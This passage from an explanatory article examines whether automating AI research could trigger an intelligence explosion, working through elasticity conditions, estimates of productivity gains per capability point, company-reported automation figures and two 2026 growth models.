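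They describe the strength of each link by an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Let *a* be the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of discovery, *b* the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery, and *c* the effect of algorithms on capability. Progress accelerates by itself, without more human researchers or more computing power, if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

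If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 5, the total is 0.8 and the growth rate falls over time. If *b* is 0.16 instead, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Good was wrong to think an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because hard-to-find ideas and bottlenecks can keep the total below 1.

Even with a total below 1, however, efficiency can grow without limit. Suppose an algorithm's efficiency starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 100% a year. With a total of 0.5, it reaches 36 after ten years and keeps growing. A total of exactly 1 is the borderline case, where efficiency grows exponentially, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, and reaches about 22,000 after ten years. With a total of 1.5, it becomes infinite after two years, at least in theory.

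To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that the condition holds only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise research productivity at Anthropic by at least 15%.

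They estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

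The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers, most of whom are not on an AI company's research staff, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would average only 2% to 4% a point. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point's effect to be growing.

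The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on the assumption that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for a closely related quantity in three areas of AI research. Putting those numbers into Cunningham's formula lowers the threshold to between 8% and 13%. At the bottom of that range, 9% would be enough for self-sustaining progress, so the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on which rough estimate is right.

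Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared. They admit that the evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. Training a leading model can take three months or more, for instance, and nobody knows how far better methods can shorten that.

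### What the companies report

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic's index of research automation, which counts research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

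AI's share of the work does not show how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. AI also helps people with the remaining tasks, so the real effect could be larger, but the index is compatible with modest acceleration. Anthropic also reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is again the company's own assessment, though here it reports less progress.

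OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company thinks the coding is worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much the coding has helped it discover. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

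### Two models from October 2026

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better AI helps research. It lets each unit of computing power do more, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the paper's model, the slower of these determines the outcome. If the return from efficiency is 1.5 and the return from taking over human tasks is 0.8, the lower figure applies and there is no intelligence explosion. A laboratory could run millions of automated researchers and still have to wait for a few people to finish the tasks that only humans can do.

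*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how early an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. Its illustrative values, including a return of 1.386, make growth about 31% faster each time software quality doubles. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take about nine, then seven, then just over five, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over four years. With noisy measurements, the first two doublings would look much like exponential growth.

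The paper cites a warning from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population had followed the curve well for centuries, but population growth rates started to fall within about a decade of the 1960 forecast.

### Narrow and broad gains

An explosion might also happen in some capacities but not others, which is Chalmers's correlation obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the research loop to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues expect this acceleration to come first in tasks that are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics.

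Even within AI research, the gains might come quickly and then slow down. If a program uses a computer chip at 50% efficiency, even the best researcher can only double that. Once AI has exhausted improvements of this kind, progress depends on the parts of research it helps with least. But a system looking for narrow improvements might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in almost every subject.
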